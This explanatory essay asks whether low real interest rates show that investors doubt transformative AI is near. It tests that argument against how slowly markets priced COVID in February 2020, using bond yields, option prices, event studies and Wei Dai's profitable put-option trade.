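# Markets' slow response to COVID in February 2020 as evidence about whether markets would foresee transformative AI

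## What would interest rates show if investors expected transformative AI?

Long-term interest rates depend partly on how rich people expect to become and whether they expect to be alive. *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 Effective Altruism Forum essay by the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, used this relationship to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, and that investors' expectations are usually worth trusting. Critics responded that investors can miss a very large event even when the evidence is public, since US stocks set a record on 19 February 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading between countries.

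Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and a forecast of when it will arrive is called an AI timeline. The essay's argument depends on two claims. The first is that the prospect of such AI would raise long-term interest rates, and the second is that investors would have noticed the prospect if it were real. Markets' slow response to COVID is relevant only to the second claim.

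### Why riches and extinction would both raise rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. A lender who earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 3% can buy about 2% more afterward. To find the real rate on most bonds, an economist has to guess how much inflation investors expect. But some governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields measure the real rate fairly directly, and Chow and colleagues relied on them.

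Their starting point is a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the yearly growth rate over that period. Rho (ρ) is the rate at which people discount the future, which reflects both impatience and the chance of dying. Sigma (σ) measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time.

People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders become scarce and the interest rate rises, which the formula captures as a higher g. Expected extinction also raises the rate, through ρ, because people have no reason to save for a future in which nobody is alive. The essay gives an extreme case in which you believe humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and the interest rate is zero. If you borrow $10, you expect to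 repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be there to collect. Borrowing remains a bargain at any rate below 100%.

For the happy case, the paper sets σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, so growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Its benchmark for an economy with transformative AI is growth of 30% a year, which gives a real rate of 31%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data collected for the paper.

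### Putting timelines into the model

Nobody is certain that growth will jump to 30%, so the paper also includes a small model with probabilities. Its timeline comes from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who in 2022 put the median arrival date at about 2040. In the paper's smoothed version, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. The economy grows at 1.8% until it arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is unaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human values, and humanity dies out. Otherwise growth jumps to 30%.

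With no prospect of transformative AI, the model's real rate is 2.8%. With Cotra's timeline the 30-year rate comes to 5.9%. Other timelines move it by very different amounts:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timeline) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

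In this model, money is worth very little after transformative AI arrives, because everyone is either dead or rich. Investors therefore value a 30-year bond mostly for the futures in which the technology does not arrive, and the extra interest they require is close to the yearly probability that it does. A 50% chance of arrival by 2032 is a little under 7% a year, and a 50% chance by 2027 is about 13%. Since money loses most of its value in either outcome, alignment hardly affects the result. Raising the probability of extinction from 0 to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

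The actual US 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over that year and was still below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%.

That is strong evidence that investors did not put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2032, but weak evidence against more moderate timelines. Even without AI, the model predicts a rate 1.2 percentage points above the actual one, an error the paper attributes to the model's simplicity. A 20% chance by 2043 would raise the predicted rate by less than that. The paper argues that the difference between scenarios is more informative than the level, but other forces move rates by similar amounts. Real rates rose about two points during 2022, and the paper considers inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy a much more plausible cause than AI. Halperin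 accepted a similar limit in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), saying that even 5% growth would be hard to infer from interest rates, and that rates are evidence against explosive growth within a short time.

The essay's historical evidence is weaker than its theory. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, but the periods overlap and inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades. There is no comparable record for extinction risk, because nobody has measured how it has changed. The essay instead uses evidence about individuals. In Malawi, for example, people whose life expectancy rose when a new AIDS therapy became available saved more and spent more on schooling. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that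 bond markets would price in the risk of human extinction.

### Why not look at stocks?

In an appendix to the essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish call it futile to look for beliefs about AI in stock prices, though these seem a more natural place to look. Their main reason is that extinction would make shares worthless, so hope and fear about AI move stock prices in opposite directions, while both raise interest rates. Even if all goes well, the companies that build the technology may not keep the profits. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a successful developer. The winner might also be a private company that is not in any stock index.

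The net effect of AI on any stock's price is also unclear. A stock's price is roughly its future profits divided by the rate at which investors discount them, and that rate rises with the real interest rate. If AI tripled profits but quadrupled the discount rate, the price would fall.

One reader replied beneath the appendix that chipmakers' shares could still be a useful gauge when compared with the rest of the market, and noted that Nvidia had risen about 161% in less than a year. The objection is partly right, because a higher discount rate lowers other share prices too. But the comparison would not reveal an expectation of extinction, because every share would go to zero together.

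### What the academic version changed

The essay claimed that explosive growth would raise real rates "under every mainstream economic model". *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay published that November, qualified this claim. It surveyed economic models, including some in which growth need not raise rates. It also added new regressions and left out the simulation with Cotra's timeline and the advice on trading.

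Risk is one way this can happen. When growth is uncertain, the rule acquires an extra term. In the essay's notation (the paper defines σ as the inverse) it becomes:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²Var

Var is the variance of growth. People who fear a bad outcome save as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate. If σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the extra term lowers the rate by only half a percentage point, which is small compared with the effect of growth jumping to 30%. The term matters more if σ is high or growth is very uncertain. Growth that lifted everyone equally would not raise rates if people cared only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', because nobody would have a reason to save less. Growth would also not raise rates if AI kept inventing new things worth buying, so that an extra dollar stayed as valuable to people after they became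 rich as it had been when they were poor. In these last two cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

The regressions used professional forecasters' ten-year expectations in up to 89 countries. Where expected growth was one point higher, real rates from inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. When the authors instead calculated real rates from ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, which gave them a much larger sample, the increase was only 0.19 points, and expected growth explained about 1% of the variation. The relationship is positive, as the theory requires, but many other factors move interest rates. Taken literally, a slope of 0.6 would mean that a jump from 2% to 30% growth raises rates by about 17 points, but it is a guess whether the relationship holds at such high growth. To limit noise, the authors had even left out cases in which expected growth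 changed by more than half a point between surveys, though they report that including them doesn't change the signs.

The paper's December 2024 version replaced "asset pricing" in the title with "real interest rates" and made the cross-country evidence central to its abstract. The current version dates from June 2026. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite it in a working paper that also describes a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI and interest rates.

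Other economists now dispute the economic claim. The essay had argued that if only a few people gained from AI, those few would become very rich and set the rate, because asset prices roughly reflect investors in proportion to their wealth. In Caleb Maresca's model, the risk-free rate instead falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) that AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may end up with less to spend. Andrews and Farboodi's own data, in which US bond yields fell around major AI releases, fit poorly with the simple rule. If Maresca is right, rates could be low even when investors confidently expect transformative AI.

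### Why believe investors?

Even a reliable formula would show only what investors expect. Chow and colleagues rely on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) to infer from those expectations what will probably happen. The EMH claims that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically by trading on it. The reasoning is that anyone who spots a price that is too low will buy until it no longer is. A price can satisfy the EMH and still turn out wrong, as long as nobody could have known in which direction.

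The EMH is hard to test because any test of whether a price was right also tests the model used to work out the right price. This is the joint hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the low rates of 2022 might mean that investors failed to foresee it, but they might equally mean that investors did foresee it and r = ρ + σg was the wrong formula. The authors therefore prefer to ask how quickly information reaches prices, and they conclude that for most things it is pretty fast.

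They argue that either investors are roughly right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors are badly wrong and others can profit from the mistake. Someone who expects transformative AI soon could bet on rising rates by shorting government bonds, or borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for instance on AI safety research.

The authors lean towards trusting investors, and they cite two cases of market foresight. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, the stock market seems to have picked out the company responsible before any definitive information was public. They also report that when the US government announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while those of companies producing radioactive metals stayed flat. Armen Alchian, an economist then at the RAND research institute, correctly inferred from the share prices that the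 bomb used lithium, and RAND suppressed his paper.

These are good stories, but they fit the question poorly. In each, the event had already happened, a few people knew the answer, and traders only had to work out which company stood to gain or lose. Pricing an unprecedented technology decades ahead is a different task. The paper lists tests of market forecasts over longer horizons as future work, which is in effect an admission of this gap.

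Their stronger argument is that investors who foresaw a rise in rates could make a very large profit. When rates rise, a bond's price falls by roughly the size of the rise multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure of how long investors wait for their money. Privately held US government bonds had an average duration of about four years and a total value of about $17 trillion, so a rise of three percentage points would cut that value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Counting only the part that comes from bonds with more than ten years to run, and rounding down, they put the potential profit at $1 trillion. They argue that it would be strange for professional investors to pass up so much money.

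A mispricing would be less strange if it were hard to profit from betting against it. The essay acknowledges that the bet is risky. Rates could fall before they rise and force the trader out, or unaligned AI could kill everyone before prices adjusted. A reader of the essay added that Jane Street, a trading firm with many employees who are familiar with arguments about AI, does not make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off.

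Another reader went further and wrote, "Market prices aren't mystical, they're aggregations of traders' cognition." On this view, hardly any trader had a probability for transformative AI in mind, so the price of a 30-year bond could not reflect one. Defenders of the essay answered that people with money at stake have a strong incentive to look for probabilities they have been ignoring. A third reader then brought up COVID, writing that a pandemic is a much more familiar idea than unaligned AI, and markets seemed to have reacted too slowly even to that. A fourth disagreed, arguing that stock prices in early 2020 had moved in line with rational expectations.

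## How late were markets in pricing COVID?

US stocks began to fall steeply on 24 February 2020, three weeks after the *New York Times* reported that many leading experts expected a pandemic. Bond yields and oil prices had already fallen in January, and shares in US companies that traded with China had done worse than the rest of the market. Investors had noticed the virus, but until late February they mostly treated it as a problem for China and its trading partners.

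The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies, and the VIX measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next 30 days.

| Date in 2020 | News | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people, then locks down Wuhan | VIX at about 13 |
| 30–31 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | Ten-year US bond yield at 1.51%, down from 1.88% on 2 January |
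| 2–3 February | Experts tell the *New York Times* that a pandemic is likely | Chinese stocks fall the most since 2015, US stock futures rise |
| 19 February | Outbreak still mostly in China | S&P 500 closes at a record 3,386 |
| 21–23 February | Outbreaks in South Korea, Iran and Italy | S&P 500 within 2% of its record on the Friday |
| 28 February | Cases appear across Europe | S&P 500 at 2,954, 13% below its record |
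| 16–18 March | US under a national emergency | VIX at a record 82.69 |
| 23 March | The Federal Reserve announces support for company borrowing | S&P 500 at 2,237, 34% below its record |

The warnings at the start of February were strong, though experts disagreed about containment. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) counted 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries. Only seven of those 83 people had not travelled in China, and WHO's committee believed it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread". Three days later, McNeil (2020), in *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say*, reported that many specialists expected a pandemic. Anthony Fauci, then director of the US institute for infectious diseases, thought one was almost certain but did not know whether it would be catastrophic. KFF Health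 News' *As Coronavirus Cases Rise In China, Researchers Forecast Outbreak*, a digest of that day's coverage, quoted both Fauci and a WHO official who thought it was not too late to contain the virus.

Italy's known cases rose from three on Friday 21 February to 152 by Sunday, according to a *Financial Times* report that Naked Capitalism's *Coronavirus* (2020) reproduced. Stocks fell sharply when trading resumed.

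### Which prices moved first?

Investors tend to buy government bonds when they expect weaker growth or cuts in interest rates, and their buying pushes yields down. The 10-year Treasury yield fell by more than a third of a percentage point in January, according to FRED's official daily series, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, while the S&P 500 ended the month roughly where it began. By 6 March the yield had fallen to 0.74%. The price of Brent crude oil was a similar early signal, falling by nearly a fifth between New Year and 10 February.

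Falling bond yields and record stock prices can be consistent, since a lower discount rate can offset a somewhat worse outlook for profits. The early fall in yields makes it hard to argue that investors had ignored the virus altogether.

Real yields fell in January and February 2020, then jumped in March. Convextrade's *5Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2020* lists the yield on five-year inflation-linked US bonds as −0.05% at the start of January, −0.28% at the end of the month and −0.44% at the end of February. The Ramsey rule predicts such a fall when people expect slower growth. But by 18 March the yield had risen to 0.63%, while much of the world economy was shutting down. If the real yield were read as a growth forecast, this rise would mean that the outlook had improved by about a percentage point since February.

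A more likely explanation is that investors were selling whatever they could to raise cash, and inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell quickly than ordinary ones. The gap between the yields on the two kinds of bond is a rough measure of expected inflation. Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction generates a real yield of -0.580%* (2021) records that the gap was 0.43% at an auction of ten-year inflation-linked bonds on 19 March 2020 and was back to 1.14% by May. Investors are unlikely to have expected inflation to average 0.43% for a decade and then changed their minds within two months.

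Option prices are the strongest evidence against the view that markets handled February well. Options become more expensive when investors expect larger price swings in either direction, so a trader did not need to be sure of a pandemic to pay more for them. In the comments on *My stumble on COVID-19*, an April 2020 post on the online forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that VIX, an index calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options, stayed flat until 20 February. The post's author replied that it had risen from about 23 January. Each was partly right. VIX rose from about 13 to nearly 19 in late January, when China locked down Wuhan, but by the day the stock market hit its record high it had drifted back to about 14, little more than before the lockdown.

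### What had investors noticed?

*Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020, *Review of Corporate Finance Studies*) is the best-known event study of the period. Its sample of non-financial companies came from the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly the whole US stock market. Ramelli and Wagner measured each company's exposure to China by counting how often its annual report mentioned importing from China or exporting to it. About 42% of companies had some exposure. They compared companies within the same industry, controlling for size, profitability and usual sensitivity to the market.

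From 20 January to 21 February, companies with one standard deviation more exposure to China had returns 1.36 percentage points lower. From 2 January to 21 February, companies with any exposure returned 2.27 percentage points less than comparable companies with none. Investors were therefore marking down exposed companies relative to others, though the study does not show that their shares were falling outright while the index rose.

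A small effect appears in the first half of January, before China confirmed that the virus passed between people. The US and China signed a trade deal on 15 January that should have helped American exporters, so good news about trade probably hid part of the effect. Still, a small difference between groups of companies over 12 trading days is weak evidence that anyone foresaw a pandemic.

Energy companies were already doing badly before 24 February, and utilities, which sell almost entirely within the US, were doing well. Consumer services, which include hotels and restaurants, had performed about as well as the rest of the market and fell severely only afterwards. Investors seem to have worked out how factory closures in China would affect American companies well before they considered that American restaurants might close too. The average company in the sample lost 38.81% between 2 January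 and 20 March, and effectively all of the loss came after 21 February.

On 22 January, United Airlines held the first US conference call with investment analysts that mentioned the virus. In the April 2020 version of their paper, Ramelli and Wagner report that the share of companies discussing it on these calls reached about 30% by 21 February and nearly 100% by the second week of March. Analysts at first asked mainly about foreign business. Worries about whether companies had enough cash came later, and companies with little cash or a lot of debt did worst in the crash.

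This cannot show how late the market was. Most event studies examine one announcement on a known date, but COVID news arrived almost every day. Ramelli and Wagner point out that any given fall might be a response to that day's news or a delayed response to earlier news. *COVID-19 and financial market response in China* summarizes another study, by Alfaro and colleagues, which found that a doubling of projected infections was associated with a 4 to 11% fall in the market's value. That shows that investors were following the case counts, but not whether they should have acted before the counts rose.

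### Was the February record a mistake?

Robert Shiller and Burton Malkiel took opposite sides in *Does Covid-19 Prove the Stock Market Is Inefficient?* Shiller, a Nobel laureate known for work on bubbles, found the market's record high in February hard to reconcile with more than a month of news about the epidemic. A few days before that high, China's toll had passed 66,000 cases and 1,500 deaths. "Were they even paying attention?" Shiller asked of the professionals. The later rise seemed just as odd to him, since stocks gained 30% between 23 March and 30 April while worldwide deaths passed 200,000. He thought prices moved with popular stories about the virus, whose spread was only loosely connected to the facts.

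Burton Malkiel, whose *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* popularised the case for index funds, replied that the most fundamental part of the efficient market hypothesis is that investors can't reliably profit from the market's errors, however large. If investors often underreacted to news predictably, professional fund managers should be able to beat the market, but most don't.

Shiller asked what a "systematic" way to profit could mean when nothing like this shutdown had happened before. Malkiel's evidence shows that the market is hard to beat on average, but a long record of fund managers' returns contains very few pandemics, so it is much weaker evidence about whether the price on 19 February was a sensible forecast.

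Some criticism of the market predates the worst of the crash, so hindsight doesn't explain all of it. *Will the Coronavirus Lead to Global Recession?*, a guest article on Econbrowser written after stocks had begun to fall, described the market as having seemed "remarkably unconcerned" for eight weeks and as still expensive.

The main defence of investors is that containment was still plausible. *My stumble on COVID-19* describes an initial belief that investors had been slow, then cites a daily table of confirmed cases by country. In that table, 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each had ten or more new cases (the post names Japan, South Korea, Italy and Iran). Until then, cases outside China had been scattered, and the US had never confirmed more than one or two in a day. On this account, investors were waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading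 in several countries at once, and they sold when they got it.

Past outbreaks also gave investors reason to wait. In March 2003, during the SARS outbreak, an index of Chinese shares fell 8.6%, then rose 14.7% in a month, according to *Pandemic or panic?*, a study of Chinese companies. Brazilian shares also recovered quickly after Zika in 2016. Even a pandemic did not necessarily mean a crash, since those of 1918, 1957 and 1968 had moved US stocks far less than COVID did. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to government restrictions and voluntary distancing in an economy dominated by services. An investor who expected the virus to spread could still have been surprised that governments closed so much of the economy.

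The defence explains why stocks had not fallen by a third before 21 February, but it explains less well why they were at a record high. Confirmed cases were also a poor guide to actual infections, because the US was testing very few people. If containment might succeed or fail, with very different consequences, options should have been expensive, but they were cheap.

The economist Scott Sumner, who generally trusts markets, suggested on 5 February 2020 that the stock market disagreed with the experts, and he kept his shares. In April he wrote on Econlib that "I was wrong", but that the episode should weaken belief in the efficient market hypothesis "only a little bit". He argued that China had brought its epidemic under control quickly, that the US had 15 known cases on 20 February, and that it was reasonable to expect rich countries with more warning to manage at least as well as China.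 He also doubted that traders could profit from the mistake, since markets might just as easily overreact to the next virus.

That is a good reason not to bet against the market next time, but it is less reassuring for someone who uses prices as a forecast, as Sumner did on 5 February when he leaned towards the market's view over the experts'.

In Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew*, John Rekenthaler, a columnist at the investment research firm, called investors "wrong, but rationally wrong". He argued that researchers predict dozens of disasters every year that never happen or hardly affect investors, and that the market had no recent experience of a crash caused by disease. He could find nothing from Goldman Sachs about the virus before 28 February. But friends had complained that, whatever evidence they produced that the crisis was foreseeable, he would cite high stock prices as proof that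 it was not, and he conceded that this was a convenient way to argue. He also made investors look more reasonable than they were by recalling that the virus had affected "only scattered Chinese cities" in mid-February. WHO had counted cases in 18 other countries two weeks earlier.

### How far should stocks have fallen?

Any answer depends on a model of what stocks are worth, which is the joint hypothesis problem again. Two simple calculations illustrate the range of answers, but they are not estimates.

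Suppose that in mid-February an investor saw a 30% chance of a disaster that would cut stock prices by 34%, and expected no change otherwise. The expected loss is 0.3 × 34%, so prices should have fallen by about 10% straight away.

Now suppose instead that the disaster would wipe out one year of profits, after which business would return to normal. If stocks trade at 20 times yearly earnings, a year's profits are one-twentieth of the price, so stocks should fall only 5% even if the disaster were certain. A 30% chance of it would justify a fall of 1.5%, which is too small to notice among ordinary market movements.

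| Chance of disaster | Right fall if stocks would drop 34% | Right fall if companies would lose a year's profits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 34% | 5% |

The first calculation assumes the price on 23 March was right, and the second implies it was far too low. A similar disagreement appears in the comments on *Covid-19*, a blog post by someone who had bet against German stocks in January. One reader thought a few bad quarters should lower prices only slightly, and the blogger replied that prices should fall by at least 10 to 20%. At 20 times earnings, that would be two to four years of profits. Fear can explain some of the gap between lost profits and the fall in prices, because investors who are very uncertain demand a higher return and so pay less for stocks. Ramelli and Wagner thought prices fell too sharply in mid-March for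 lost profits to be the only cause.

A reader commenting on Sumner's post suggested that perhaps the market had correctly given the virus even odds of being serious or mild, and it turned out to be serious. But a 50% chance of a 34% fall should take 17% off the price. For the record of 3,386 to include that discount, the index would have had to be worth about 4,080 without the virus, some 26% more than at New Year, which isn't credible. A 10% chance fits much better, since it requires a virus-free value of about 3,500, or 8% more than at New Year.

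So the record could have been reasonable if the chance of an economic disaster was around 10%. That estimate is compatible with experts calling a pandemic likely, because a pandemic would not necessarily shut down the economy. Someone who put the chance of a pandemic at 60%, and thought one pandemic in six would shut down the economy, would arrive at 10%.

Option prices don't fit even this. A VIX of 14 corresponds to a typical monthly move of about 4%. Even if investors had expected only the virus to move stocks, that would allow at most a 1 or 2% chance of a 34% fall within 30 days. Unless they expected the danger to take more than a month to develop, they badly underestimated it.

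### What does the rebound show?

On 18 August the S&P 500 closed at 3,389.78, just above its February record, after a 51.5% rally (Choe, Veiga and Troise 2020). Someone who bought at the peak and held on had lost nothing. This suggests that large companies suffered less lasting damage than March prices implied, and it makes the February price look more reasonable as an estimate of long-run value. Shiller had already conceded by the end of April, when the index was 14% below its peak, that being alert to the epidemic might have given investors only a small advantage.

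But investors in February could not have counted on what happened in between. The Federal Reserve announced new support for corporate credit on 23 March, and a $2 trillion relief bill became law four days later. The five-year real yield ended the year at −1.59%, about 1.5 percentage points lower than it began, which raised the value of future profits. *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels and the Stock Market Reaction* (Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund, 2021) tracks stocks in 61 countries from January to September 2020. News about the pandemic lowered returns until the first week of April and had no detectable effect after that. The paper suggests that central banks' bond-buying programmes explain the change, though its method can only establish when the change happened.

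The recovery therefore can't show that investors judged the danger correctly in February. It also doesn't change the fact that traders could have profited at the time. A trader who sold at the record high and bought back at the March low would have ended up with about 50% more shares.

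## What do the profitable COVID trades prove?

On 10 February 2020, nine days before the stock market's record high, Wei Dai bet about 10% of an investment portfolio that US stocks would fall. Dai, a programmer known for an early proposal for digital money, had previously invested only in index funds. The bet returned about ten times the stake and roughly doubled the portfolio. Because Dai had used only public news, some people concluded that COVID had refuted the efficient market hypothesis (EMH).

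### How did the trade pay?

Dai bought put options, contracts that give the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. The first purchase Dai reported in *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020), a LessWrong discussion page, was a put on the S&P 500 with a fixed price of 3,000 and an expiry date of 17 April. The index was above 3,300 when Dai bought it. The put would expire worthless unless the index fell by more than a tenth by the expiry date.

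A put gains value when the index falls or when traders expect larger swings. Suppose, for illustration, that the put cost 30 points. When the S&P 500 reached 2,237 on 23 March, it was 763 points below the put's 3,000 strike, so the put would have been worth about 25 times its cost. Expectations of larger swings raise the put's price even if the index is still above 3,000, because until the put expires, its price also reflects the chance of further falls. Dai gained from both effects in the March panic, but a put can also lose much of its value as soon as traders calm down.

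Dai later bought another put with a lower strike price. Such puts are cheaper because they need a bigger crash to pay off, so the same money buys more of them and gains more if traders become frightened.

Several figures for Dai's profit circulated in 2020, mostly because the updates came at different times. Dai also reported percentage gains, which leave out the original stake, so a gain of 700% means that each dollar had become eight dollars.

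| Update in 2020 | First put, per $1 staked | Second put, per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|
| First public mention, up 125% | $2.25 | |
| Up 700% | $8 | |
| Up 1,000% | $11 | |
| Up 1,500% and 2,300% | $16 | $24 |
| Highest reported, up 2,600% and 5,200% | $27 | $53 |

The position first lost about 40%, because stocks kept rising after Dai bought. In February 2026, Dai recalled a peak of 30 to 50 times the stake, which fits the last row. Dai sold some of the puts on the way but exchanged many for puts with later dates, which became almost worthless when stocks recovered. About 80% of the paper profit disappeared, leaving the tenfold return.

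In a $100 portfolio, Dai's $10 stake would have become $100, bringing the total to $190 if the other $90 held its value. The size of the bet therefore mattered as much as the forecast. An experienced options trader in the same thread considered 5% of an account a big position and recommended 1% or less. At 1%, Dai's trade would have added 9% to the portfolio.

### How strong is one win as evidence?

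When the first put was worth eight times its cost, Dai wrote that the market must have priced in less than a one-in-eight chance of things getting this bad. "At least for me", Dai added, this was the final nail in the coffin of the efficient market hypothesis.

The arithmetic is right. If a put is fairly priced, its average future value is about what it cost, so it can be worth eight times as much at most one time in eight. But events with a one-in-eight chance happen fairly often. Suppose you were 90% confident that the market priced such dangers correctly, and thought that if it didn't, a bet like Dai's would return tenfold half the time. If prices were correct, it would do so at most 10% of the time. Seeing a tenfold return should then lower your confidence from 90% to about 64%, which is a large drop but still leaves correct pricing more likely than not.

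Dai attributed part of the gain to luck. Dai had not predicted that Russia would refuse to join Saudi Arabia in cutting oil production, or that US health agencies would bungle and delay testing for the virus. Dai had also lived in China and had a father born in Wuhan, though a reader answered that this was useful background knowledge and shouldn't count as luck.

Dai, who didn't know at the time that options were unusually cheap, also counted their low price as luck. That is fair when judging the trader, but not when judging the market, because every professional could see how cheap options were.

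The usual objection is a selection effect, in which people report winning trades but not losing ones. Its best-known statement is *The EMH Aten't Dead*, published on 15 May 2020 by Richard Meadows, a former market reporter. Meadows praised Dai's openness but compared successful investors to the winners of a national coin-tossing contest. About one person in 32,800 will call 15 tosses in a row correctly, which is some 10,000 people in a country the size of the US. To anyone who didn't understand probability, they would all look like experts.

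The comparison needs adjusting because Meadows's contestants each flip their own coin, whereas everyone who bought puts in February 2020 was betting on the same event, so they all won or lost together. The losers missing from this comparison are mostly people who bet on earlier scares, such as SARS or Ebola. Someone who bet a tenth of their portfolio on each of nine earlier scares, lost every bet, and then made Dai's tenfold return on a tenth of what remained would still be down by about 26%, ignoring any growth in the rest of the portfolio.

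Dai accepted that other people should discount the trade for this reason, but argued that Dai need not, having picked it before knowing the result. That is largely correct, but it doesn't help anyone else, because Dai first mentioned the trade in public when it was already up 125%. One reader asked whether registering bets in advance would solve the problem, and it would have helped a good deal. There is some evidence that Dai was worried about the pandemic before the trade made money, since Dai reports starting on 8 February to collect ideas for limiting the pandemic, and then sending them to people who worked on preparedness.

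### Does the EMH allow someone to win?

Meadows also argued that a profitable trade doesn't contradict the EMH, since somebody has to trade on news before prices can reflect it. On this view, you can beat the market if you have an advantage that others lack.

Alexei Andreev had co-founded a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency by algorithm. In a July 2020 talk, *Dissolving the “Is the Efficient Market Hypothesis Dead?” Question*, he argued that market efficiency can only be a matter of degree, because funds improve their methods every day and so must have been missing something the day before. He thought hardly anyone had a program that detected pandemics and sold stocks. At most funds, people probably had to make the decision themselves, which took a few days, and then they had a lot of money to move.

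A comment below the talk cites a 1980 result by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If information is costly to gather, prices can't reflect all of it, because then nobody would profit from gathering it. This explains profits from expensive research better than it explains Dai's. The expert warnings were in the *New York Times* and took almost no money or effort to read. The harder task may have been watching for a kind of event that moves markets perhaps once in a generation.

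The delay lasted longer than a few days. Dai bought two weeks before the steep falls began, and options were still cheap nine days after that purchase, so professional investors had time to make a decision manually.

One reader of *Open & Welcome Thread* suggested that a market which makes such a mistake only every few years is "nearly unexploitable". The reply was that an index fund takes five to ten years to double, so one chance a decade to make five times your money would matter a lot. Both can be right, because a rare mistake could make a patient investor rich even if the market is a good guide on most days.

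Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had long believed in the EMH and publicised Dai's trade. By mid-March, according to Econlib, he had begun to wonder whether markets respond badly to some unusual kinds of event. He also bought stocks on 23 March, the day of the low. That spring he listed "a huge EMH failure" over COVID among the things that people who had worried early now knew. But in the same list he wrote that the virus would damage only about two years of earnings, while stock prices depend on fifteen or more, so prices mainly reflected central bank policy. If so, much of the crash came from fear that central banks would do too little. Traders who failed to foresee the crash in February had then misjudged policy as well as the virus, and it is harder to argue that they should have foreseen it from the public evidence.

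### How easy was it to profit?

Anyone who wanted to follow Dai had little time. In the comments on *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, a LessWrong post from that spring, several readers describe missing most or all of the profit. One reader sold stocks just after Dai's trade became public, bought back the following Monday and gained about 3%. Stocks rose by around 5% at that point, enough to make anyone who was unsure abandon the bet before most of the crash. Another reader asked on 19 February how to bet on a fall, spent too long looking for a clever way to do it, and gave up when the bank required a phone call to unlock the account.

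Such obstacles explain why few amateurs made money, but they don't explain market prices, because a hedge fund can buy options without calling its bank first.

Trades other than puts also made money. A reader of *Open & Welcome Thread* had bought shares in an American mask manufacturer in mid-January and sold most of them after they rose eightfold. Another had bought shares in companies that sell software for remote work and was up about 30%. Again, nobody knows how many people lost money on other shares and didn't mention it.

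Dai timed the purchase of the puts better than their sale, and lost most of the paper profit. Dai underestimated how fast the Federal Reserve and Congress would act, and decided in late March to keep most of the remaining puts because the market seemed "too optimistic about the epidemiology", but stocks kept rising. A critic later argued that the loss showed the trading was closer to gambling than to skill. Dai replied that someone else had sold similar puts too early, and that both cases showed people can beat the market without being able to time their exit.

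That reply is reasonable about the money, but the exit matters more than Dai allows as evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Dai disagreed with the market twice about the same pandemic, and the second time the market was right. Selling in time also helps less if the seller then misses the recovery. Another LessWrong member described an acquaintance who sold all their stocks around February 2020, avoided the crash, and still hadn't bought back when the two discussed it.

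### Did Dai do it again?

Meadows said he would believe that someone could beat the market if they were extremely rich or had a complete record of returns, compared with a suitable benchmark and adjusted for risk. Dai's February 2026 account partly meets the second standard. After the COVID trade, Dai traded more or less full time for a couple of years and then did less. Over six years the portfolio grew to roughly nine times its starting value, while the S&P 500 returned 127%. Without the initial doubling, the portfolio would have grown to about 4.5 times its starting value, or roughly 28% a year against 15% for the index.

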